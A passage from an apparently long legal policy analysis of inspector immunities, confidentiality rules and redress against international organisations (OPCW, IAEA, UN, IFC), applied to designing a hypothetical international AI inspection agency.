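This check would need to be adapted somewhat for the Agency. A customs officer can compare a gas detector with its description but cannot see whether the test program on a laptop also copies files. M's experts could examine the program in advance, and the Agency could publish the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. At the border, M would only have to confirm that the fingerprint of the program on the laptop matches the published one.

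In return for their protection, inspectors must respect local law, keep to their written mandate and accept an escort if the state wants one. They may not operate the plant themselves. A state that suspects abuse can consult the Director-General, who may, but need not, waive an inspector's immunity on conditions much like the UN's. Any waiver must be express, so an inspector does not lose immunity by answering a police officer's questions.

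When inspectors leave the country they inspected, they lose their diplomatic protections but remain immune from legal action over their official acts. Ten years later, a chemical company still can't sue an inspector over a report, even if the inspector returns on holiday.

### Nuclear inspectors and the Natanz incident

The IAEA's inspectors work under older rules that make it easier for states to obstruct them. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which dates from the early 1970s, the IAEA needs each state's consent to each inspector. The state has thirty days to reply, but silence does not count as consent. Under an additional protocol, which the IAEA drew up in 1997 and which states may choose to accept, an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months, and the state must issue a visa within a month of a request.

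A state may also withdraw its consent to an inspector later. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent to several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there, including specialists in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, accepted that the agreement formally permitted this but said the withdrawal seriously affected the inspections. If a state's refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors can consider what to do, much as the OPCW's Executive Council can.

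In late October 2019, Iran stopped an IAEA inspector at the entrance to its Natanz enrichment plant because, according to Iranian officials, a detector had repeatedly signalled traces of explosive nitrates. Iran cancelled the inspector's accreditation and briefly prevented the inspector from leaving the country. The IAEA rejected Iran's description of events, and its acting head told the Board that preventing an inspector from leaving was unacceptable.

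Iran was entitled to screen visitors for explosives at a plant where an explosion could be disastrous. It was probably also entitled to refuse entry until it had resolved its suspicions. Keeping the inspector in the country is much harder to defend, because someone who has left cannot endanger the plant. The factual dispute remained unresolved because each side relied on its own account and no neutral laboratory had tested a sample. By the time Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, the two sides had more serious disputes.

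The Agency could face the same problem at the entrance to a data centre if a guard claimed to have found malicious software on an inspector's laptop. It would be easy to write a rule in advance that lets the guard keep the laptop out, requires both sides to seal it for examination by an independent laboratory, and allows the inspector to leave the country at any time.

### How the Convention guards company secrets

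Chemical companies worried that inspectors would see their formulas and production methods. The Convention addresses this concern in a second annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which starts by limiting what inspectors learn. They may request only the data they need for their mandate, may not record unrelated things they happen to see, and must take away as little confidential material as possible. The inspected state can point out equipment or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one site may stay there, locked up.

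Information is confidential if a state designates it as such. Staff may not reveal it to unauthorised people, even after they leave the job. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. The state must be notified at least thirty days before an employee gets access to its confidential information. For inspectors, the list that designates them serves as this notice.

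The annex offers less protection once confidential information has been disclosed. The Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach, or if a member state alleges one, and must discipline staff who broke the rules. In serious cases the Director-General may also waive immunity so that a national court can try the offender.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) narrows that power. The Director-General should consider a waiver only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and someone has suffered damage. The accused can appeal against the waiver. States should then start legal proceedings, but each state decides whether its law applies. The OPCW's own penalties for former staff are a written censure, a ban on re-employment and the loss of benefits such as pension savings.

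Under the annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for a breach by its staff, so the company bears the loss. The United States addressed this problem with a 1998 Act that lets people sue the US government for wrongs that OPCW inspectors commit while carrying out the Convention.

Disputes over a breach that involve both a member state and the OPCW go to a commission of twenty independent members, four from each region of the world. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding decision only between two states that have both agreed to one. The OPCW's description of the commission's work lists no route for a company to bring a case, so a company has to persuade its government to act. The OPCW reports that the members practised on a simulated dispute at the commission's 2018 annual meeting, and that a senior official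 described them as well equipped to act "if called upon".

### The leak over Douma

The OPCW applied these rules after a leak about its most disputed investigation, into a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. Its final report found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Then, in May 2019, a website published an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector that questioned whether two gas cylinders had fallen from the air.

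The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes an inquiry from July 2019 to February 2020. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails. They found that the inspector who wrote the assessment had given university professors a USB drive with material in the OPCW's highest secrecy category. A second inspector had kept discussing such material with staff after leaving the organisation. The report called both breaches deliberate and serious. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

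The second inspector later challenged the resulting censure before the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. According to the blog post *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded the inspector 20,000 of the 350,000 euros requested. The post, which is strongly critical of the inspector, also notes that the tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

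Even a long inquiry could not trace how the document reached the public. An international organisation cannot search a former employee's home or compel a witness to speak; only a state's police can do that. Strict secrecy also made it difficult for the OPCW to answer the two inspectors' supporters, who regard them as whistleblowers, because it could publish little of its evidence. The Agency would need a protected internal procedure for inspectors to challenge findings, preferably heard by outsiders with clearance to read the file.

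### An inspector accused of copying weights

Suppose the Agency has adopted the chemical rules. On the last day of an inspection in M, the company's logs show that someone copied 300 gigabytes of model weights to the laptop of the inspector from N. The inspector denies it and has a flight to H that evening.

M's police may not arrest the inspector or read the laptop's contents. Border officials may check that the laptop is the approved machine, but they cannot learn from this what is on the disk. An objection to the inspector takes thirty days, and M can allege a breach, which the director must then investigate, but the inspector could pass the weights to someone else overnight.

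These rules worked for chemical plants partly because inspectors can't leave with the plant itself, as they could with a model's weights on a laptop. The Agency needs an extra rule for laptops. If the company can show a log of a large unexplained transfer, the inspector should still go home, but the laptop should stay in M, sealed by both sides, until they examine it together. M might abuse this rule to hold back an awkward test result, so the Agency could have the right to send its results to H first, up to a limit of, say, 100 megabytes. That limit leaves enough room for a report but is only one three-thousandth of the size of the weights.

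Once the inspector has left M, only official acts remain immune. If the mandate allowed the Agency to take a copy for testing in H, the copying was official and M's complaint is against the Agency. If the mandate did not allow this, the inspector was probably stealing, and the director should say so publicly. Under the approach in the Cumaraswamy case, M's courts would give that finding great weight and could hear the prosecution. An express waiver would be safer, because without one the inspector's lawyer would argue that everything done on the visit was official.

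The OPCW's conditions for a waiver require damage, which would be a problem here because stolen weights may sit on a disk for months before anyone uses or sells them. The Agency should be able to waive immunity as soon as it has good evidence that someone copied the weights.

M would then have to get custody of the inspector. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens, and N may have no law against betraying an international body's secrets. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires each member to treat a breach of Euratom's secrecy rules as a breach of its own protected secrets, and to prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction if another affected member or the European Commission asks. Under a similar clause, N would have to prosecute the inspector itself if M asked. N might do so half-heartedly if its own companies had benefited, but M could at least hold it to a treaty obligation.

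### Approval by both sides

A state that fears this kind of theft will want a say in who inspects it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity, and set up an inspectorate. When the inspectorate decided to visit a suspected site, the state concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours, but both that state and the state that called for the inspection would have to have approved the inspectors.

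The states most likely to accuse each other would be rivals such as the United States and China, and each would distrust a finding by people it had not approved. If both had approved the team, the losing state would find it harder to dismiss the finding.

However, two vetoes quickly shrink the pool of inspectors. Suppose the inspectorate has 100 qualified inspectors and each rival accepts 60. Only 20 might be acceptable to both, and those 20 may not include anyone who understands the hardware at the site. The draft tells the inspectorate to work with states on lists of approved inspectors. Final lists would help, but the draft does not expressly stop a state from withdrawing its approval after it learns of an inspection. A dispute over one inspector could use up the 24 hours allowed for gaining access.

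The rule is also written for inspections that a state has requested. But under the same draft, the inspectorate's council can propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work. There is then no requesting state, and only the inspected state has a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same distrust differently. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but the Director-General picks the inspectors without needing the requesting state's approval. The team may not include nationals of either state. The requesting state may send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules remain untested between real adversaries.

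They are still a better model for the Agency than a double veto. Refusing individuals does little harm when there is time to replace them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors have ongoing physical access to AI chips at first, and a state could reasonably reject a candidate for such a long posting. For a surprise visit, M should have to settle its objections in advance and accept a minimum number of inspectors with each necessary skill. After the Agency announces the visit, M should have no power to change the team.

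## Who can sue an immune organisation, and what redress remains

An inspector's immunity for official acts lasts for life, and an organisation keeps its immunity until it chooses to give it up. A person whom an international body injures or ruins may therefore have a sound legal claim that no judge will hear. However, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to have a court or tribunal decide disputes about their civil rights, such as claims over property, contracts and injuries. A state that has joined both this Convention and an immunities agreement has promised an organisation that its judges will dismiss certain claims, even though it has also promised the claimants a hearing.

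Organisations are rarely parties to human rights treaties, so a claimant who loses in a national court brings a human rights complaint against the state instead. National courts differ in how they handle the conflict between immunity and the claimant's right to a court. Many apply the immunity regardless of the consequences for the claimant. Where an organisation's founding treaty leaves the matter open, American courts ask whether the dispute arises from commercial activity. European courts tend to ask whether the claimant had another way to seek redress.

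### The power plant at Mundra

In 2008 the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra in Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the plant's owner to follow an environmental plan and let the Corporation withdraw its support if the owner did not. An internal audit later found that the owner had not followed the plan and that the Corporation had supervised the project inadequately. In 2015 local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the Corporation in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They alleged that coal dust, ash and cooling water from the plant had contaminated the surrounding air, land and sea.

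The 1945 Act gives designated organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was almost complete (absolute immunity). In 1952 the State Department announced that it would support immunity for foreign governments' sovereign acts but not for their commercial ones (restrictive immunity), and Congress wrote this distinction into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The lower courts granted the Corporation absolute immunity, and the claimants asked the Supreme Court to apply the current restrictive rule instead.

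On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court agreed with the claimants by seven votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts compared the Act to a civil rights law of 1866 that gives everyone the "same right" to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". He reasoned that such wording keeps two groups equal as the law changes, and that Congress could have written "absolute immunity" if it had meant that. Justice Breyer, the only dissenter, relied on the Act's purpose, history and consequences, according to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Foreign Relations 3d*. The Corporation had warned of a flood of foreign lawsuits, because a development bank's ordinary work is lending. Roberts replied that the Act sets only a default level of immunity. The UN's convention and the Monetary Fund's founding treaty grant fuller immunity, but the Corporation's charter does not.

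The claimants still had to fit their case into an exception in the 1976 Act, which covers lawsuits "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere. They argued that the Corporation, acting from Washington, had paid out the loan and neglected its supervision. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this was not enough. It reasoned that the plant had caused the harm in India, and that paying out the money would not have been wrongful without that harm. The judges relied on an earlier case in which a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was hurt by a train in Austria. The sale of the pass was not enough to bring that case within the exception.

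The claimants also argued that the Corporation had waived its immunity, because its charter, much like the World Bank's, lets people sue it where it has an office. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected this argument in 2017. It reads such clauses as allowing only lawsuits that help the organisation do its work, such as claims by bondholders, who would not lend if they could not sue. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The litigation had lasted seven years and changed American law, but no court had decided whether the Corporation had been negligent.

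When a trial judge dismissed the case in 2020, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* said of the predicted flood of lawsuits that "there won't even be a Trickle". The judge's reasoning would also help the Agency, because it would make its decisions in H and mostly affect people in other countries.

### Two programmers in Darmstadt

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency (ESA) operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, but were never on the agency's payroll. A British company supplied them at first, an Irish company then took over their contracts, and later they worked through companies of their own. When the Irish company ended the arrangement in 1990, the men sued ESA in the German labour courts. They relied on a German law under which a business that uses workers from an unlicensed supplier can become their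 employer. ESA claimed immunity, and its council refused to waive it. German courts at three levels dismissed the claim without deciding whether the men were employees.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), all seventeen judges found that Germany had not breached the Convention. A state may limit access to its courts if the limit serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim, and preserves the essence of the right. Protecting organisations from interference by individual governments was a legitimate aim. A "material factor" in proportionality was whether Waite and Kennedy had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". The Court thought they did, because they could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which was independent of ESA's management, or sued the companies that had hired them out.

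The European Court of Human Rights applied this test less strictly than its wording suggests. The Appeals Board heard only staff, and the dispute was about whether the men were staff. The Court ruled that the Board could decide this itself and that the men should have asked it to. It also ruled that the test should not force an organisation to litigate over each country's employment law. A separate commission, which screened cases at the time, had reached the same result by only seventeen votes to fifteen.

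Some national courts have been more demanding. In 2005 France's highest civil court let a dismissed employee sue the African Development Bank, which had no staff tribunal at the time of the dispute. In 2009 Belgium's highest court considered the quality of the alternative to court as well as its existence. It refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because governments appointed the members of its appeals commission for short terms and the commission did not hold public hearings. Such rulings give organisations an incentive to set up a decent tribunal, because those with one will usually keep their immunity.

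### No alternative for the relatives from Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a UN safe area guarded by Dutch peacekeepers, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. In 2007 a foundation representing some 6,000 relatives, together with ten individuals, sued the Netherlands and the UN in The Hague. Dutch courts at three levels held that the UN was immune. The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands had denied them access to a court. They had a strong argument under the 1999 test, since the UN had set up no other procedure that could hear their claims.

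In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that the lack of an alternative remedy does not by itself make immunity a breach of the Convention. The relatives were challenging a military operation under the Security Council's powers to keep the peace. Letting national courts review such operations would allow individual states to interfere with the UN's central task. It made no difference that the case concerned genocide, because immunity determines which court may hear a claim and does not excuse the conduct.

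Whether claimants have another route to redress matters a great deal when a court considers immunity in an employment dispute, but the court may not require one when a claim challenges an organisation's most important work. This favours organisations but is hard on victims, because that work is usually also where an organisation can do the most damage. After the Srebrenica massacre, victims' relatives recovered something only because they could sue the Netherlands, which, unlike the UN, had no immunity. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the losses suffered by the families of about 350 men who had sheltered in the peacekeepers' compound. The percentage reflected the judges' estimate of the men's chance of surviving if the soldiers had let them stay.

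### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti had no recorded cholera outbreak for at least a century before October 2010. That month people began to fall ill along a river downstream from a base where the UN had housed peacekeepers from Nepal, a country with recent cholera cases. Sewage from the base had almost certainly contaminated the river. Over the following years about 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill.

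The UN's convention seemed to offer the victims in Haiti a remedy. Section 29 obliges the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character". The UN's agreement with Haiti also called for a three-member claims commission, with one member chosen by each side and a chair chosen jointly. The UN has provided for such commissions in its agreements with host countries for decades but has never set one up. In November 2011 lawyers for some 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN mission and asked for a commission.

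In February 2013 the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. It did not explain why a claim about negligent sewage disposal, which any neighbour could bring against a private landowner, was not a private law claim. Victims then sued in New York. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. The victims had argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity while ignoring Section 29. The appeals court held that, under the convention, the UN keeps its immunity unless it waives it, whether or not it performs its other duties.

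Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, condemned the UN's refusal as legally indefensible. On 1 December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and said the UN had not done enough about the outbreak, but he did not accept legal responsibility. He announced a plan to spend $400 million over two years on treatment, clean water and help for the families worst affected. Contributions from governments were voluntary. By 2020 they had reached about $21 million, roughly 5 per cent of the planned amount, or about $26 for each person who had fallen ill.

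A cap on compensation could address the fair objection from supporters of immunity that a judgment for billions of dollars might have ended peacekeeping in several countries. The UN already had one. In 1998 the General Assembly limited payments for death or injury in peacekeeping operations to $50,000 per person. Even then, 10,000 deaths could have cost $500 million, which may explain the UN's refusal better than its legal reasoning does.

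### Substitutes for a court

Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025), written for the International Law Commission, lists the procedures organisations use when nobody can take them to court, from negotiation and mediation to arbitration and tribunals. Staff have the best options. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled on the OPCW inspector's censure, serves about sixty organisations and can cancel a decision or award money. The UN has had its own two-level system for staff disputes since 2009. ESA's Appeals Board can even hear one employee's case against another if ESA's head has refused to lift the second employee's immunity.

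Suppliers' contracts usually include an arbitration clause. ESA's founding treaty requires one in written contracts other than staff contracts, and the UN's standard terms contain one. Arbitration is private, and its decisions normally bind both sides. But a small supplier may not be able to afford it, and an organisation that refuses to pay may still be immune from execution.

People with neither a job nor a contract with the organisation are much worse off, though a government sometimes takes up their claims. In 1965 the UN paid Belgium $1.5 million to settle claims by Belgians whom its troops had harmed in the Congo. ESA's rules allow a member state to take a dispute over damage caused by ESA to an international arbitration tribunal. Victims who rely on this route depend on a government that may not want a dispute with the organisation. Haiti's government, which relied on the peacekeepers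 for security, never pressed the cholera claims.

Claims commissions can handle thousands of similar injuries, but only if the organisation agrees to set one up. In practice, UN missions use local review boards staffed by their own officials. These boards deal reasonably well with car accidents and damaged crops but are poorly suited to judging the mission's serious mistakes.

Development banks have created inspection panels. The World Bank's dates from 1993, has three members and takes complaints from groups of people who say the Bank broke its own policies and harmed them. The panel investigates and reports to the Bank's board, which decides what to do. The panel cannot award compensation. A similar office at the International Finance Corporation audited the Mundra loan. Its audit gave the villagers the evidence for their lawsuit but no compensation.

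Insurance is the simplest way around immunity, because insurers have none. Host countries commonly require organisations to insure their vehicles for this reason. But an insurer normally pays only what its customer is legally liable for, and it can argue that an organisation immune from suit has no liability to cover. The policy, and preferably the treaty too, should therefore let victims claim directly from the insurer and bar the insurer from relying on the organisation's immunity.

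### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

The International Law Commission's articles on responsibility did not address claims like the tin brokers', but the Commission has worked on disputes involving organisations since 2022. Governments have told it that immunity can leave people without justice. Reinisch, who leads the project, quotes Guatemala's view that access to justice "must never be set aside as a result of prerogatives of immunity". The Commission adopted twelve draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). It released the final version of its annual report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026). Governments and organisations can comment before a second reading, probably in 2028.

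Six of the guidelines deal with private claimants. Fife, who chaired the committee that drafted them, explained them in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026). Under Guideline 9, an organisation's immunity from suit and enforcement "is to be respected" by states. Some members wanted "shall" because respecting immunity is often a legal duty, and others wanted "should" because guidelines only recommend, so they compromised on this phrase.

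Under Guideline 10, organisations should try to settle their disputes with private parties and "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement. This wording comes from Section 29 but drops the limit to disputes of a private law character. The change matters because the UN relied on that limit to reject the Haitians' claims. It would also matter to the company in M, since a dispute over an order to stop training an AI model is hardly a private law matter. But Fife describes the duty as one of conduct, not result, so an organisation that makes a serious attempt and fails has complied.

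Guideline 11 recommends making courts or "reasonable alternative means" more widely accessible. The drafters took that phrase from the 1999 European judgment and from a UN human rights committee's decision in a labour case against the Philippines. The alternatives must be effective and must not be arbitrary or amount to a denial of justice. They need not resemble a court, and an ombudsperson could be enough. If an organisation chooses arbitration or a tribunal, guideline 12 requires a fair procedure. The draft does not oblige an organisation to waive its immunity.

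A claimant could not win a case on these guidelines alone, because they are not binding and do not settle what a national court should do when an organisation offers no means of redress. They would be more useful to treaty drafters. The Agency's founders could turn guideline 10 into a binding clause and add the named tribunal and deadline it lacks.

### How much immunity an organisation needs

The best case for near-absolute immunity starts from the concern that one member's courts would decide policy for all members. Even if the Agency won every case, the prospect of years of litigation might make its staff reluctant to report bad news about a rich company. An exception for commercial activity is also harder to apply to organisations than to governments. Buying boots is marginal to a government's work, but lending is what a development bank was founded to do. Judges who look only at the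 form of a transaction will therefore expose some organisations' main work to lawsuits and not others', for reasons unrelated to independence.

The best argument for restrictive immunity is that organisations that choose to trade should be open to lawsuits, as other traders are. The State Department argued in 1952 that people doing business with governments needed courts to determine their rights. A supplier with no legal remedy will charge more or refuse to sell, so the organisation gains little from its immunity. Founders who need broader immunity can still write it into the treaty, and then have to defend that choice to their own parliaments. The Corporation's experience is also evidence against the predicted harm. It has kept lending since 2019, and the plaintiffs who forced the change collected nothing.

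Restrictive immunity is the better rule for contracts, but it does very little for bystanders. Running a military camp is not commerce, so the Haitians would probably have lost under that rule too. It mainly benefits suppliers, such as the American software company that an appeals court allowed to sue ESA in 2010, and suppliers can usually obtain an arbitration clause anyway. The European test fits the problem better because it depends on what other remedies the claimant has. Its weakness is that the Srebrenica decision removed the sanction, loss of immunity, in the cases where organisations have been least willing to provide an alternative.

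### A training run stopped by mistake

Suppose the treaty lets the Agency order a company to stop training a model that may be dangerous. Sixty days into a training run, the Agency misreads a log and orders the company in M to stop. The Agency takes ninety days to admit the mistake, while chips that cost the company $2 million a day stand idle. The company loses $180 million, which is nearly twice the Agency's annual income if fifty members each pay $2 million a year.

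Under near-absolute immunity, M's judges would dismiss the company's claim. Under restrictive immunity they would almost certainly do the same, because ordering a business to stop is an exercise of public authority that no private trader could perform. If M is a party to the European Convention, the company could argue that its right to carry on its business is a civil right and that M must ensure it has some alternative to a court. M would cite the Srebrenica decision, but that decision relied heavily on the Security Council's special role in keeping peace, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a technical inspectorate.

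If M's own regulator enforced the order, the company would do better to sue M. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an EU measure that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the Security Council had put him on a sanctions list. The court reviewed only the EU's measure and did not disturb the UN's immunity, but its ruling meant that European governments might be unable to apply the UN's list. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. The Agency could expect similar pressure if its members' courts kept striking down national measures that enforced its orders.

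Providing a review from the start would be wiser. A standing panel of three, with at least one member who understands AI training, could have the power to lift a stop order and a duty to decide within ten days. In the example, that would cut the loss to $20 million. The order should stay in force during the review because the company can save its partly trained model and resume later, but the public cannot undo a disaster. Compensation should be available only for serious carelessness and up to a fixed limit. Without a limit, one mistake could bankrupt the Agency, and fear of that could make inspectors too slow to stop a dangerous run.

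### Testing for a fee

The Agency might charge developers for tests, either to spare its members' budgets or because companies want a certificate to show customers. Under the 1976 American Act, an activity's nature, not its purpose, determines whether it is commercial. The Supreme Court asks whether private parties engage in trade through that type of activity. Private firms already test AI models for payment, so a contract under which a developer requests a test and pays the market price would look commercial, even though the Agency's purpose is to protect the public.

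Charging a fee does not by itself make an activity commercial. A government that charges for a passport is not trading, because nobody can buy a passport from a competitor. If the treaty makes the test compulsory, fixes the fee and bars untested models from release, the Agency is acting as a regulator. A voluntary test with official consequences is harder to classify, for example if a certificate exempts the developer from later inspections.

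The closest precedent comes from shipping. In February 2006 the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. In Genoa, survivors and relatives sued Rina, an Italian company that had inspected and certified the ship on Panama's behalf. Rina argued that this gave it immunity. In 2020 the European Union's highest court held that the lawsuit could go ahead as a civil and commercial matter unless the Italian judges found that Rina had used public powers. Rina had been paid under a private contract to check the ship against rules that others had made, and Panama held the power to punish any failure to meet them.

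Unlike Rina, the Agency would get its immunity from its own treaty, and a broad clause there would also cover commercial work. If the treaty is silent and the Agency depends on the American Act, how it charges could decide whether people can sue it in the United States. The founders should settle this in the treaty. They could fund compulsory tests through a levy and keep full immunity for that work, but accept lawsuits or arbitration over any tests the Agency sells. If the Agency competed with private testers while immune from claims over bad work, it would also have an unfair advantage.

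### A model wrongly passed as safe

Suppose the Agency carelessly tests a model and reports that the model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. Criminals then use it to shut down a hospital in M, and a patient suffers permanent injury because surgeons have to postpone an operation.

The patient can sue the model's developer, which has no immunity, and perhaps the hospital. That may be enough redress. A European court would probably count the claim against the developer as an alternative to suing the Agency, as one did with the programmers' claim against the companies that hired them out. But the developer may be insolvent, or may have a defence because it relied on the Agency's finding.

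If the Agency has near-absolute immunity, the patient's case against it fails at once. Restrictive immunity would help the patient only if the test was commercial and M's law covered it. If M had the American rules, the patient could rely on a third part of the commercial exception, which covers acts abroad that have a direct effect in the country, but would have to argue that an injury caused by criminals was a direct effect of a test in H. A patient who sued in H would face the same objection as the villagers of Mundra, because the attack in M caused the harm. The 1976 Act has a separate exception for non-commercial injuries, but American courts generally require the whole wrong to have happened in the United States, and the exception excludes claims based on misrepresentation or discretionary decisions.

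Even without immunity, the patient could lose. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim against a ship classification society whose surveyor had let a damaged cargo ship sail after temporary repairs. The ship sank within days. The judges thought it would be unfair to make a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea pay for the lost cargo. But three years later the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. On that reasoning, an injured patient has a better claim than a company that has only lost money.

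States have already built a better remedy for oil spills. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are international organisations that pay victims when a shipowner can't pay in full. The money comes from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the current main Fund's treaty expressly lets them sue it in the courts of the member state where the damage occurred. A similar fund for AI, financed by large developers, would let the patient claim in M without asking a judge there to review the Agency's test.

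Such a fund would need a limit per incident, as the oil funds have, and rules for deciding which harms a model caused, which is much harder to establish than the source of an oil slick. The fund would also take away some of the pressure on the Agency to avoid mistakes, since developers would pay for them. An independent panel with access to the test files should therefore investigate every large payment involving a model the Agency had passed, and publish what went wrong.

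## What happens when states refuse, sanction or withdraw

Like the people who want to sue it, an organisation with a complaint against a government may have no court to hear its case. National judges seldom overrule their own government's foreign policy, and only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. If a member arrests the Agency's staff or closes its office, the Agency has to use a procedure the member accepted in advance, ask other members for help, or leave.

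### Arbitration, decisive opinions and moving the seat

Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States, disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and the President of the International Court of Justice picks the third if the two sides cannot agree. In December 1987 Congress passed a law to close the New York mission of the Palestine Liberation Organization, which the General Assembly had invited as an observer. The UN said this would breach the agreement and asked for arbitration. The United States replied that it had not yet enforced the law, and later said that arbitration would serve no purpose. On 26 April 1988 the Court held unanimously that a dispute already existed, that the United States had to arbitrate, and that a state cannot use its own laws to escape a treaty.

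No arbitration followed. The Justice Department sued to close the mission, and in June a federal judge in New York ruled against the department. He read the law as not applying to the mission because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open, as the UN had wanted.

Either side can also block arbitration by refusing to name its arbitrator, because the clause lets nobody else make that appointment. In 1950 the Court held, on a similar clause in the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, that the UN Secretary-General could not form a tribunal by appointing the third member when one side had not named its own. The Agency's agreements should let someone outside the dispute appoint any missing arbitrator after, say, thirty days.

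The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities uses advisory opinions instead. When the UN and a member disagree about the convention, a UN organ asks the Court for an opinion, which both sides must accept "as decisive". In 2000 a Malaysian judge followed such an opinion and ended a case against Param Cumaraswamy, a UN rapporteur whom companies had sued in Malaysia. But the Secretary-General cannot request an opinion himself. The General Assembly or another authorised organ has to vote to request it, and the Agency would need its own authorisation, as the IAEA received in 1957.

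An organisation can leave its host state as a last resort, but the law limits how it does so. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab members of the World Health Organization wanted to move its regional office from Alexandria to Amman. Egypt pointed to a clause in the 1951 host agreement that required two years' notice to end it. Others thought the clause did not apply to a move. On 20 December 1980 the International Court of Justice declined to base its answer on the clause. It held that, whatever the text provides, an organisation and its host owe each other a duty to consult in good faith about whether and how to move, negotiate an orderly transfer, and give reasonable notice. The office stayed in Alexandria for about twenty years and then moved to Cairo.

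These duties protect the host as well as the organisation. If H became hostile, the Agency could not lawfully fly its servers out overnight, and in practice H could stop the plane. Meetings are easier to move than laboratories, and when the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in November 1988, the General Assembly held its debate on Palestine in Geneva instead.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

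Iran's 1974 inspection agreement with the IAEA requires it to admit inspectors to its nuclear sites for as long as it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA maintains that the agreement does not allow a suspension. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of those sites, and the following month Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as security and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes. A deal on resuming inspections, reached in Cairo in September 2025, lasted about ten weeks.

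The IAEA has two formal remedies against Iran. It can request arbitration, except over its Board's findings, and the Board can report Iran to the Security Council. Such a report could add little pressure after earlier UN sanctions returned in late September 2025, a month after Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring them. Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions are valid.

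By November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. They had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but could not verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim for the aggressor's act, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV.

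Iran has the weaker legal case, because the agreement makes no exception for a threat of attack. Its practical worry is harder to dismiss, because an inspector's report on what survived a bombing would help anyone planning the next one. Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

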